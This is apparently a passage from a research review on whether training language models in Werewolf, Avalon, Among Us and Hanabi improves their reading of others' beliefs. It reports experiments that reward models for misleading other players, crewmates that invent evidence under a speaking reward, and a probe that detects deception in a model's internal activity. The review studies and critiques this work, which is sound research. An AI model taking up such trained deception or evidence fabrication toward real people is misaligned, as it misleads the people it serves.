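| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 | 78 | 46 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65 | 71 | 47 | 65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | 70 | 33 | 44 |
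| GLM-4-9B | 58 | 69 | 29 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | – | – | 29 | 38 |

The baseline for the Avalon scores is 60%, which a model would get by calling everyone good, since three of the players in a standard five-player game are good. Qwen2.5-7B started below this baseline and ended well above it, while the other three models ended about ten points above it. DeepSeek-7B has no finished Avalon result. In early runs, it gained accuracy on one team while losing accuracy on the other, and Zhang and colleagues describe the curve they print as a placeholder until a stable run is complete.

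They also checked whether Qwen2.5-7B made better use of evidence as a game went on:

| Stage of the game | Avalon, before | Avalon, after | Werewolf, before | Werewolf, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mission or day | 58 | 71 | 42 | 53 |
| Second | 48 | 85 | 38 | 68 |
| Third | 41 | 80 | 34 | 75 |

Before training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated. After training, it did much better on later days and missions than on the first. A better estimate of how many players are evil, or more neatly written answers, would not explain this pattern. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) had reported a similar pattern in a separate network that learned to predict everyone's role while learning to play. The network's accuracy rose over successive days, while that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall.

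The model improved in all four repeated runs of the Werewolf experiment, by 20.2, 17.4, 35.7 and 14.8 percentage points. Response length did not increase to match, so longer responses don't explain the gains. The improvement in social reading is therefore well supported, at least within these games.

It is less clear how much of the gain is theory of mind. Some useful evidence in these games has little to do with minds. Werewolves do not normally kill each other, so a player who dies at night is probably a villager. In Avalon, if someone sabotages a two-player mission, at least one of the two must be evil. A model that learned to apply such rules consistently would improve most on later days, when there are more deaths and missions to reason from.

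This reward also covers only players' roles, such as whether Ben is a werewolf, and not their beliefs, such as whom Ben suspects. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) addressed beliefs in *MultiMind* by training a small separate network to estimate how strongly each player suspects every other. Their agent then searched for statements that would lower the others' suspicion of it. But they built the belief estimates into the agent, as Aitchison and colleagues did with their soldiers, so this study also doesn't show whether practice at deceiving would have produced them.

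### The quiet Assassin

The result that looks most favourable to deception training comes from Avalon. Zhang and colleagues repeated the outcome-reward experiment but kept the model in one role throughout each run, either the Assassin, Merlin, an ordinary good player or an ordinary evil player. Only the model playing the Assassin improved clearly and steadily.

The Assassin has to pass as good for most of the game. Its final task, identifying Merlin, is close to theory of mind because Merlin is the only good player who knows who is evil. If one player keeps rejecting teams that include an evil member, even before any mission has failed, the Assassin can ask how that player could have known. So a model rewarded only for winning on the deceiving side apparently became better at working out what someone else knew.

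However, the model did not improve by deceiving more. Its responses became much shorter as its reward rose. The researchers read the games and found that the trained Assassin often gave brief agreement during discussions and votes and saved its effort for naming Merlin. Staying quiet helps conceal a role but gives little practice in planting false beliefs.

The rules explain why this role was easier to learn. If the good side completes its missions with probability $g$, and the Assassin then names Merlin correctly with probability $a$, evil wins with probability

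$$(1 - g) + g\,a$$

As an invented example, let $g$ be 0.7. An Assassin who picks one of the three good players at random has an $a$ of one third, so evil wins 53% of the time. Doubling $a$ raises this to 77%, even if the evil side lies no better. An outcome reward therefore works much like a belief reward for the Assassin, because the outcome depends heavily on one guess about one player.

The ordinary evil player showed no sustained improvement. Like the Assassin, it has to hide its allegiance and wins if the Assassin names Merlin, but it does not make the guess. This suggests that the Assassin learned because its reward depended on reading someone correctly, and that having to deceive was not enough.

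Even the gain in reading is partly an inference. The paper reports how often the Assassin's side won and how much the Assassin wrote, but not how often it identified Merlin. A quiet Assassin might win more because it gives less away, which would lower $g$ rather than raise $a$. Since an untrained model always played Merlin, the Assassin may also have learned to spot a habit that gave Merlin away, such as being the first to accuse an evil player. The Assassin knows who its allies are, so it could use that habit to identify Merlin without considering what anyone knows.

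### Training a Minion to misdirect votes

Training in One Night Werewolf targeted deception most directly. The model played the Minion, chose an innocent player as its target, and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a successful Minion to think about beliefs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, analysed a three-player version with two werewolves and a Robber, who may secretly swap roles with one of them at night. The werewolves do not know whether a swap took place. Let $\alpha$ be the probability they give, after the discussion, to the Robber having swapped with nobody. In the equilibrium that Jin and colleagues describe, the Robber's expected payoff, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, is

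$$1 + \frac{1}{2\alpha} - \frac{1}{4\alpha^2}$$

The formula applies only when $\alpha$ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the payoff rises from −1 to 1 over that range. The Robber's result therefore depends on what the werewolves believe, regardless of what the Robber actually did, and it does best when it leaves them exactly undecided.

But a learner can get better at choosing what to say without getting better at estimating such beliefs. Jin and colleagues built an agent in which reinforcement learning trained only the choice of tactic, such as honest evidence or a deceptive accusation. The beliefs came from an existing language model that the training did not change. The agent played better, although its ability to judge what others thought stayed the same.

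These are the gains that Zhang and colleagues report for the Minion between the first and last 20 training steps, in per cent:

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes kept off the werewolf | Wins for the werewolf's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

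All five models improved, but three improved only a little. The order of the models may not be reliable, because four runs of Qwen2.5-7B gave gains of 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9.

A Minion that chooses its own target can increase its reward by persuading the others to suspect someone new, or by picking a player they already suspect and joining in. Joining in requires some ability to read the other players but little deception, and the reward does not distinguish it from persuasion.

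A second experiment, in Avalon, measured persuasion more directly. Other players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the trained model, and voted again. The model earned reward for moving the result in an assigned direction. All five models improved, by between 10.6% and 21.3%, and the other players shifted their votes after reading the messages. This is good evidence that training can increase social influence, but the messages did not have to be false, so the training did not necessarily involve deception.

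Influencing language models may also require little understanding of what they think. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 untrained open-model configurations to rate their suspicion of certain players, on a scale from −3 to +3, before and after reading an accusation. A werewolf's mild expression of suspicion raised listeners' suspicion of the target by 0.30 on average, and a direct accusation raised it by 0.74. Among listeners who already trusted the accuser, werewolves raised suspicion about as much (0.96) as villagers did (0.94).

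A Minion could therefore win more votes by saying "Ben is the werewolf" instead of "I wonder about Ben", regardless of who is listening. This shortcut, like the werewolf's flat denial, would work less well on stronger listeners, since Yang and colleagues found that models with at least 30 billion parameters tended to resist accusations from werewolves they already distrusted.

### Training the whole good side

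The largest gains came when Zhang and colleagues trained every player on one side together and combined the rewards:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{influence}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{events}} - \text{penalties}$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each part counts. In Werewolf, the influence reward measured whether other players followed the model's lead in voting out a werewolf, and the rewarded events included executing a werewolf. The penalties were for unreadable answers and for revealing secret information in ways the rules forbid. Winning itself earned no reward, although a side that keeps executing werewolves will usually win.

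In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, and its reading score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. In the nine-player game, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. In Avalon, it rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%, though the paper does not specify which side was trained.

The researchers then tested the nine-player good side against werewolves controlled by nine models, with 100 games against each. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. Its F1 score for finding werewolves ranged from 0.52 to 0.64.

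Voting together can't alone explain these wins. Suppose the villagers in a nine-player game with three werewolves and no special powers always agree on a victim but choose at random. They have to pick a werewolf on each of the first three days, because any mistake leaves as many werewolves as villagers after the next killing. Their chance of winning is 3/8 × 2/6 × 1/4, or about 3%. The trained players must have found werewolves far more often than they would have by choosing at random.

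The set-up may have helped them, however. The good players were all copies of one model and the werewolves were not, so a good player could look for allies whose writing resembled its own. The modest F1 scores suggest that this was not a reliable clue, if the players used it at all. A Seer whom everyone believes would also help the villagers find werewolves without their having to infer what other players were thinking.

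*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out. GPT-4.1's villagers won 35% of their games with the Jester and all 11 games in which an ordinary villager replaced it. Some of this difference was inevitable because the Jester could also win. But GPT-4.1's werewolves knew who their partners were and still voted out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of the main games, which lost them the game. Players who thought about what the Jester wanted would not have done that. Villagers can therefore achieve high win rates in ordinary Werewolf by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking much about other players' aims.

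Part of the trained side's gain may have come from using abilities the model already had. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues told the good players to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B's win rate was 21% with neither instruction, 30% with beliefs only, 12% with influence only and 34% with both. The other four models also did best with both, but the influence instruction alone didn't lower their win rates as it did for Qwen3-4B.

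The trained model also scored higher in blind ratings of complete nine-player games. Its average for social reading was 2.25 out of 5, which is still low but clearly better than the untrained model's 1.35. The paper attributes the ratings to invited people, but one of its checks excludes games in which a model that had also served as an evaluator played the werewolves, so some ratings may have come from a language model.

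Players on the good side in Werewolf had no reason to mislead anyone, yet they became much better at reading other players, as we would expect from the argument about detecting lies.

### Does playing improve reading without a belief reward?

Two other studies tested role inference in models that had practised both sides of Werewolf. Xu and colleagues gave no reward for guessing roles. They had Llama-3-8B suggest several statements for each turn and grouped similar ones into strategies, such as pretending to be the Seer. An algorithm for solving games worked out which strategies paid off, and the researchers trained the model to prefer those. They did this three times, testing each version in 100 games:

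| Side | Role-inference accuracy, first version | Third version | Win rate, first version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Villagers | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

This is the best evidence from these games that learning to play well can also improve how well models read other players. The werewolves became especially good at spotting the Doctor, with accuracy rising from 0.49 to 0.67. The margins of error on the overall accuracies are about 0.06 or 0.07, so the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

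However, the opponent in every test was the third version, so that version was tested against itself. It may have recognised a Doctor because it would have said the same things in that role. Villagers from later versions also had better teammates, whose clearer statements would have made everyone's role easier to infer. And because the model practised every role, the study can't show whether practising lying helped.

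Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, avoided the problem of familiar opponents by testing on 51 games between people. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. The model first imitated expert players, who had written down the reasons for their decisions, and practised predicting players' roles. It then played many games against a mixture of other models and learned from judgements of individual moves.

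| Measure | Starting model | After imitation | After playing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies each player's side | 63.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| F1 for finding werewolves | 0.552 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| Votes for a werewolf when on the good side | 66.5% | 71.1% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

All the improvement in identifying roles came from the first stage. Playing raised the model's average win rate from about 55% to 61% and made it a more deceptive werewolf. GPT-4o's villagers made more mistakes against it. Playing did not make the model better at telling who was on which side, although its votes improved slightly.

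This counts against the idea that practice at lying makes a model better at reading other players, but not decisively. After imitation, the model was already as good as the human players at identifying sides, so it may have had little left to learn from the games. Ye and colleagues also tested the model in a version of Werewolf with a new role, the Hunter, who can shoot another player when eliminated. The model won 56% of its games, compared with 51% for the model that had only imitated experts, which is a small transfer to a very similar game.

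### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to train a language model on Werewolf or Avalon and then test it with false-belief questions. Zhang and colleagues do not use such questions. Their abstract mentions better prediction of other players' future decisions, which would be closer to theory of mind than guessing roles, but none of their experiments measures how well the model predicts those decisions.

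They also did not test whether the trained Minions had become better at social reading. They could do this with their existing models and questions by giving each Minion the role-inference task from Werewolf before and after deception training.

An easy control to add would be a second copy of each model that sees the same hidden card and joins the same discussions, but earns reward when the others vote for the real werewolf. Both copies would practise persuasion, but only the first would have to mislead anyone. If the first copy improved more on role inference and false-belief questions, that would be evidence that practising deception improves theory of mind more than practising persuasion alone.

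## Among Us: training the honest players and measuring the deceivers

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) comes close to making this comparison in Among Us, another hidden-role game. The researchers rewarded honest players for turning suspicion towards the real culprit, and later rewarded the culprit for turning it away. They measured how well honest players could identify the culprit, but not whether the culprit learned to judge what the others believed. Other researchers have studied how well models play the culprit without such training.

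### The game

Most players are crewmates, who move between rooms and complete tasks. One or two are impostors, who know everyone's role and try to kill crewmates without witnesses. When someone reports a body, the players meet, discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or, in some versions, by surviving until time runs out.

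The map in Among Us gives players evidence they don't have in Werewolf. If Red claims to have been in the kitchen, a crewmate who was there knows whether that is true. Catching a lie like this takes a good memory but little theory of mind.

In Sarkar and colleagues' version, four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. Crewmates can't see anything else while they work on a task, so they can miss a murder in the same room. At a meeting, each survivor speaks twice, for about one sentence each time.

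### A listening loss and a speaking reward

The researchers trained RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their baseline was standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded crewmates for winning and for completing tasks. Like the outcome rewards in Werewolf, these rewards give little guidance about any single vote or message.

They therefore polled the living crewmates before each discussion and after every message, asking whom they would vote for. The polls did not affect the game. The listening loss uses the probability that a crewmate gives to the true impostor:

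$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau_t^i)$$

Here $q$ is the true impostor, $\tau_t^i$ is everything crewmate $i$ has seen and heard up to time $t$, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. A crewmate who assigns the true impostor a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one who assigns 80% has a loss of 0.22. Training to lower this loss serves the same purpose as a belief reward, although technically it is supervised learning from a known answer.

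The speaking reward pays a crewmate when its message makes the others more certain of the truth:

$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$$

$C_t$ is the set of living crewmates, and $t'$ is the time of the previous poll. Suppose Red is the impostor, and the three surviving crewmates give Red probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, or 1.0 in total. Green says that Red was leaving the room where the body was. The probabilities rise to 60%, 60% and 50%, or 1.7 in total, so Green earns 0.7.

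When Sarkar and colleagues later trained impostors, they reversed the sign of this reward. If Red accuses Green and the total falls from 1.7 to 1.2, Red earns 0.5. This is an unusually direct form of deception training, because the impostor's reward grows as the others' beliefs move away from the truth. But the program measures those beliefs, so the impostor can learn which messages work without predicting what anyone thinks.

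### What improved

In the standard test game, the untrained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of the time. Crewmates trained with the full method won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which is over four times their size. The ranking of the methods was broadly the same on other maps and with different numbers of tasks and players.

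Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning greatly increased the win rate, and then adding the speaking reward increased it only a little more. Crewmates that had learned to identify the impostor often shared their suspicions without any extra reward for doing so.

Sarkar and colleagues took a model that could already identify impostors and continued training it with standard reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for winning and completing tasks. The model quickly lost that ability and became equally likely to vote for anyone. Crewmates trained this way still outperformed the untrained models, probably because they had learned to complete tasks. An outcome reward can therefore improve a model's results while destroying its ability to identify deceivers, even with a deceiver in every game.

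The researchers also tested how often models of different sizes identified the impostor before and after training on the listening loss alone:

| Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 169 million | 15% | 60% |
| 1.5 billion | 20% | 62% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 65% |

With four players alive and the option to abstain, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The gain is large but may not involve much reasoning about minds. The smallest model did nearly as well as one about 40 times its size, which suggests that simple clues were enough. Players in the training games also acted at random, and untrained models supplied the discussion, most of it unfocused, so the crewmates must have learned largely from their own observations, such as seeing a murder or watching someone leave the room. They may have learned more from the discussions in later training, but the paper reports only win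 rates for that stage.

### Impostors that also learned

Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates and impostors in turn, each against earlier versions of the other side, so that crewmates could not rely on one impostor's habits. After a few rounds of training, the crewmates' win rate in the standard game settled at 51% to 56%, depending on the run.

The impostors learned to accuse others in the style crewmates used. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor. They apparently had not learned to consider why a player might make an accusation. The impostors' tactic did not require much insight either, since untrained impostors also copied the crewmates' way of talking to some extent.

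The crewmates often invented evidence to persuade others to eject the real impostor, because the speaking reward depended on whether listeners reached the right conclusion, not on whether the message was true. This makes the contrast between honest players and deceivers less clear, but it does not explain the results in the table, because the training behind those results included no reward for speaking.

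Training on beliefs can produce shortcuts too. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled into staying silent, so that only the impostor spoke and everyone voted it out. In other runs they all waited in the starting room and could catch anyone who left. Crewmates using these conventions won nearly every game at first, but the conventions would fail with a partner that had not learned them. The researchers prevented them by keeping one crewmate's training fixed.

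### Better impostors, but not better crewmates?

Sarkar and colleagues did not test their impostors' understanding of beliefs, so the best available evidence on deceivers comes from models that received no training on the game. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a text game inspired by Among Us and Mafia. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons, apparently because it was more persuasive in discussion. GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3 at conversation in general, so this advantage may have little to do with theory of mind.

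Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, compared 18 models over 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models only the rules and no suggestions for how to deceive. Each model received one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. The expected probability that an impostor wins is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R_i)/400}}$$

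where $R_i$ is the impostor's rating and $R_c$ is the crewmates' average. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 has an expected win probability of 64%. It gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat, whatever anyone believed during the game.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings than other models when playing impostors, but similar ratings when playing crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning are "comparatively much better at producing deception than detecting it". If so, whatever makes a model good at deceiving does little to help it detect deception, which would count against the claim that practising one improves the other.

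The paper shows a gap in winning, but the design of the games could have produced it. Players came from a mixture of models, so each model was one of two impostors or one of five crewmates. A strong model has less influence on the result when it is one of five, so crewmate ratings would be more alike even if some models were much better at detecting lies. Crewmates can also win by completing tasks, and impostors can win by lasting 50 steps. In 400 further games between two models, the larger Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The reasoning models also had not been trained specifically to deceive.

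The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Phi-4's internal activity under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then used it to detect deception in Among Us. It scored 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phi-4's internal activity therefore indicates when it is acting deceptively, but the classifier may largely be detecting the impostor role, which the prompt states. The result does not show whether Phi-4 represents what its listeners believe.

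*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) gives another reason to separate winning from deceiving. In 1,100 games, impostors mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely raised their win rates.

### AmongUs-X

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tried to measure deception without relying on who wins. His benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games. Before each discussion and again just before the vote, every living player states how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. The questions are about players the model is dealing with, rather than characters in a story as in written false-belief tests.

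He measures an impostor's success at deception by how much suspicion of it falls during a meeting:

$$\Delta S_i = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j \in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i) - b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right)$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates who answered both times, and $b_j(i)$ is the probability that crewmate $j$ assigns to player $i$ being an impostor. If three crewmates' suspicions go from 40%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 15%, the average fall is 5 percentage points and $\Delta S_i$ is 0.05. Mirakhor scores detection as 1 minus the average squared error of a player's beliefs.

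In most of the games, one model played all the crewmates and a different model played all the impostors. Mirakhor rated each model on its win rate in each role and compared the ratings with his eight measures, one of which has two parts. The table gives the correlations across 20 models:

| Measure | With crewmate rating | With impostor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs about who is an impostor | +0.81 | – |
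| Reducing suspicion of oneself | – | +0.22 |
| Agreement within a side on whom to vote for | +0.83 | +0.50 |
| Making progress while surviving | −0.44 | +0.47 |
| Truthful claims about one's location | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| Shifting the group's votes | +0.39 | +0.01 |
| Changing one's own beliefs in meetings | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Coordination: supporting each other's claims | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Coordination: spreading out on the map | −0.22 | 0.00 |

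Models that won often as crewmates usually had accurate beliefs about who the impostors were. Winning as an impostor was only weakly related to reducing suspicion, and the margin of error included zero. A win-based rating is therefore a poor guide to how well a model deceives, at least when deception is measured by reduced suspicion.

The first result also makes Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion harder to accept. In AmongUs-X, one model played all the crewmates, so its skill had more effect on the outcome of the game, and its rating reflected detection well. Mirakhor also found that larger open models were better at detecting impostors but no better at reducing suspicion, which is nearly the opposite of what the Elo ratings suggested. The two studies used different models, rules, prompts and measures of deception, so neither pattern is well established.

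The correlations also don't show that survival matters more than deception. Mirakhor calculated his margins of error by resampling games and meetings. If the 20 models are treated as a sample instead, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about −0.25 to 0.60 for deception and from 0.03 to 0.76 for survival. The survival measure also counts kills, which by definition bring an impostor closer to winning. With two other rating methods, the correlation for detection fell to 0.44 and 0.48, so even the detection result depends partly on the rating method.

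### When suspicion rises anyway

When each of the 21 models played against copies of itself, it raised suspicion of itself during meetings by an average of 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points, depending on the model. But for the model with the smallest average rise, the results varied so much between meetings (a standard deviation of 15 points) that suspicion must have fallen in many of them. Mirakhor therefore goes too far in concluding that impostors win by killing and surviving without successfully deceiving anyone.

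The measure also doesn't compare the result with what would have happened if the impostor had stayed silent. Crewmates share evidence in meetings, so suspicion of the real impostor should normally rise. Suppose it would have risen from 30% to 80%, but a good alibi limits it to 50%. The impostor has lowered the final figure by 30 points and still scores −0.20. An impostor that faked a task convincingly before the meeting may also score low, because it starts with almost no suspicion to reduce. *Lies We Can See* (2026) presents a version of Among Us in Minecraft that lets researchers study such non-verbal deception in a three-dimensional space.

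The benchmark also gives both sides substantial help. After a kill, the program supplies the impostor with an alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie, and it rejects messages in which the impostor confesses. With these message checks, 55% of impostors' messages contained a deceptive alibi, versus 18% without them. To help the listeners, the program checks players' claims about where they were and can mark them as lies in the listeners' prompts. The results therefore depend on both a model's own ability to plan or catch a lie and how well it uses this help.

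Detection was weaker than Mirakhor's description of it as "solved" suggests. In games with four crewmates and two impostors, crewmates' detection scores averaged 0.75. Before anyone has died, a crewmate could score 0.76 by giving each of the other five players a 40% chance of being an impostor. In games with only one impostor, crewmates averaged 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the same kind of guess, so the evidence had improved the models' estimates in those games.

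The accuracy of the stated beliefs is also somewhat uncertain. Mirakhor reports that they are accurate to within about 2 percentage points when different models play each other. But in the data behind that figure, impostors make up only 2% to 6% of the players crewmates judged, although the rules imply at least 20%. When models played themselves, the proportion was a plausible 29%, and the stated probabilities were off by about 11 points on average.

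Even a perfect measure of how much suspicion fell would not show how the impostor reduced it. Mirakhor asks players who the impostors are, but not what they think the other players believe. An impostor might use a standard alibi that works on most listeners, as the flat denial does in Werewolf.

### What each seat requires a player to infer

A crewmate has to work out who the impostor is, a hidden fact about the game that it can often infer from what it saw. The impostor already knows this, but it would benefit from knowing whom each crewmate suspects. Those suspicions are beliefs, so playing the impostor gives a model a better reason to practise theory of mind. But an impostor can also win by killing without witnesses or copying the crewmates' accusations, and a reward for winning will reinforce those methods too.

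Sarkar and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to infer hidden roles without being rewarded for lying. Crewmates trained only on wins and tasks also faced a deceiver, yet they failed to learn to identify it. What the researchers rewarded mattered more than the presence of deception, as with the rewards for reading other players in Werewolf and Avalon. The results don't show that training as an impostor would have taught the model less, because the researchers used the listening loss on crewmates.

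To isolate the effect of deception, researchers would need to train copies of the same model as impostors and as crewmates, with equal amounts of play. Before and after training, each copy would predict whom every other crewmate suspects, and the researchers would check its answers against polls like those Sarkar and Mirakhor use. One version of the experiment would reward correct predictions in both roles, and the other would reward only winning. If impostors improved more at prediction than crewmates when only winning was rewarded, that would suggest that deceiving teaches a model something about others' beliefs.

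Both copies should then play the opposite role and answer matched true-belief and false-belief questions, because Sarkar and colleagues tested their crewmates only on variations of Among Us. The prediction score should give most weight to cases in which crewmates disagree. Otherwise a crewmate, unlike an impostor, could score well by assuming that everyone shares its suspicions.

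## Hanabi: cooperative training with hidden information

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which all players share one score. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and so depends on hints from the others. Because nobody gains when a partner believes something false, training on Hanabi gives a model a reason to think about what others know without rewarding it for deceiving them. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the game and tested it on other tasks.

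### What a good hint requires

The pack has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one with each discard. Three wrong plays end the game.

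In an opening position from Ramesh and colleagues, a player we can call Ann holds a red 3, a yellow 1, a white 3, a blue 2 and a white 1. Her partner Ben can see these cards. If he points out her 1s, she knows she can play either, because every pile needs a 1. If he points out her yellow card, she learns only its colour, and just three in ten yellow cards are 1s. She would play it only if she asked herself why Ben had used a token on it. If he points out her white cards, even asking that wouldn't help, because she couldn't tell the 1 from the 3.

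Now suppose Ann plays her yellow 1, and a third player, Cara, starts the white pile. Ann knows that her other card is a 1, but not that it is white. If she can see no other 1s, she will estimate a 9 in 13 chance that it still fits, and she may well play it. Ben can see that the card is white and no longer fits, so he should tell her its color. To work that out, he has to separate what Ann knows from what he sees and predict what she will do. A werewolf deciding what to tell the villagers faces much the same problem, except that Ben's hints have to be true.

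### How well language models play

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. They used three kinds of prompt. The simplest, Watson, gives little more than the current position. Sherlock adds strategy advice and lists what each card in every hand could still be, given what its holder knows. Mycroft requires the model to work out those lists itself and keep notes from turn to turn.

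Reasoning models generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others below 10. The best averages, about 15 to 18, were close to the lower quartile of 80,699 human games recorded online. When the researchers gave four of the strongest models Mycroft instead of Sherlock, the average score fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping track of what everyone knows was evidently a hard part of the game, and Sherlock does much of it for the model.

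A high score doesn't guarantee that players understand each other. Programs built only for Hanabi have reached about 24 points in two-player games with copies of themselves. But *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs trained this way develop conventions that often fail with unfamiliar partners. For example, two copies might come to treat any hint about red as a signal to play the oldest card. Like the simulated players in the signalling game, they could then score well by following the convention without working out what a partner knows.

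### Learning from o3's ratings

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters. Teaching it to imitate turns by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its average score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning on a fresh copy worked much better. This training used about 6,000 examples from o3's games, with o3's ratings of the possible moves on a scale from −1 to 1. Qwen chose a move in each position and received that move's rating as its reward. It didn't play out games during this training, and it got no reward for winning or for correctly stating what its partners knew.

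| Prompt | Average score before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock (lists supplied) | 4.8 | 12.3 | 156% |
| Mycroft (model keeps its own notes) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 388% |

The averages come from 20 games per prompt, with deals that were not in the training data. The 388% gain looks more impressive mainly because the model's starting score was so low. In points, it gained slightly less with Mycroft than with Sherlock.

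In the opening position above, the untrained Qwen rejected a hint about Ann's 1s as redundant because she held them and so supposedly already knew about them. This confuses what her partner can see with what she can see. It also misread the rules, concluding that no card could go on an empty pile. The copy that had imitated stronger models pointed out the 1s, and its partner played one.

This could reflect better perspective-taking, but pointing out the 1s is a standard opening that a model can memorize, and the trained copy's explanation left out one of Ann's two 1s.

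### What carried over

Ramesh and colleagues compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on four tasks outside Hanabi. All the figures are percentages:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| EventQA, 64K | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| EventQA, 128K | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| EventQA, 800K | 37.2 | 43.6 |
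| IFBench, average of ten attempts | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| IFBench, at least one success in ten | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025, average of ten attempts | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025, at least one success in ten | 73.3 | 73.3 |

EventQA consists of multiple-choice questions about events in long texts. The table gives the length of these texts in thousands of tokens (words or word fragments). IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and AIME is a mathematics contest. The gains on IFBench and AIME are too small to mean much.

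The guessing game gives the clearest result. Across both runs, the trained model's teams won 289 of 400 games, compared with 243 before training, a difference probably too large to be luck. In each round, ten copies of the model each choose a whole number, and they win if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. They can't talk, see each other's numbers or find out how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

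Suppose the target is 304 and ten players each choose 30. Their total of 300 is too low, but if they all add 1, the total of 310 is too high. As long as they all choose the same number, they can only reach multiples of ten. A player who expects the others to add 1 might therefore stay at 30. This takes some thought about the other players, though very little about their beliefs. A player who randomly kept its number some of the time would help the team just as much.

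### Theory of mind or record-keeping

None of the four tasks is a standard false-belief test, and Hanabi gives little practice with false beliefs. Everyone hears every hint, so nobody has missed something as Sally has. Players may misread why a partner gave a hint, but mostly they are ignorant rather than mistaken. Ben can track what Ann knows about her cards by listing the hints she has received. This has something to do with theory of mind because the list records her knowledge, but updating it is much like tracking which object is in which box.

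Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the notes in Mycroft taught the model to track changes over time. The EventQA results fit this explanation, since the largest gain came with the longest texts. However, the model read only the passages that a search program selected from those texts, so the improvement may have come from making better use of incomplete extracts.

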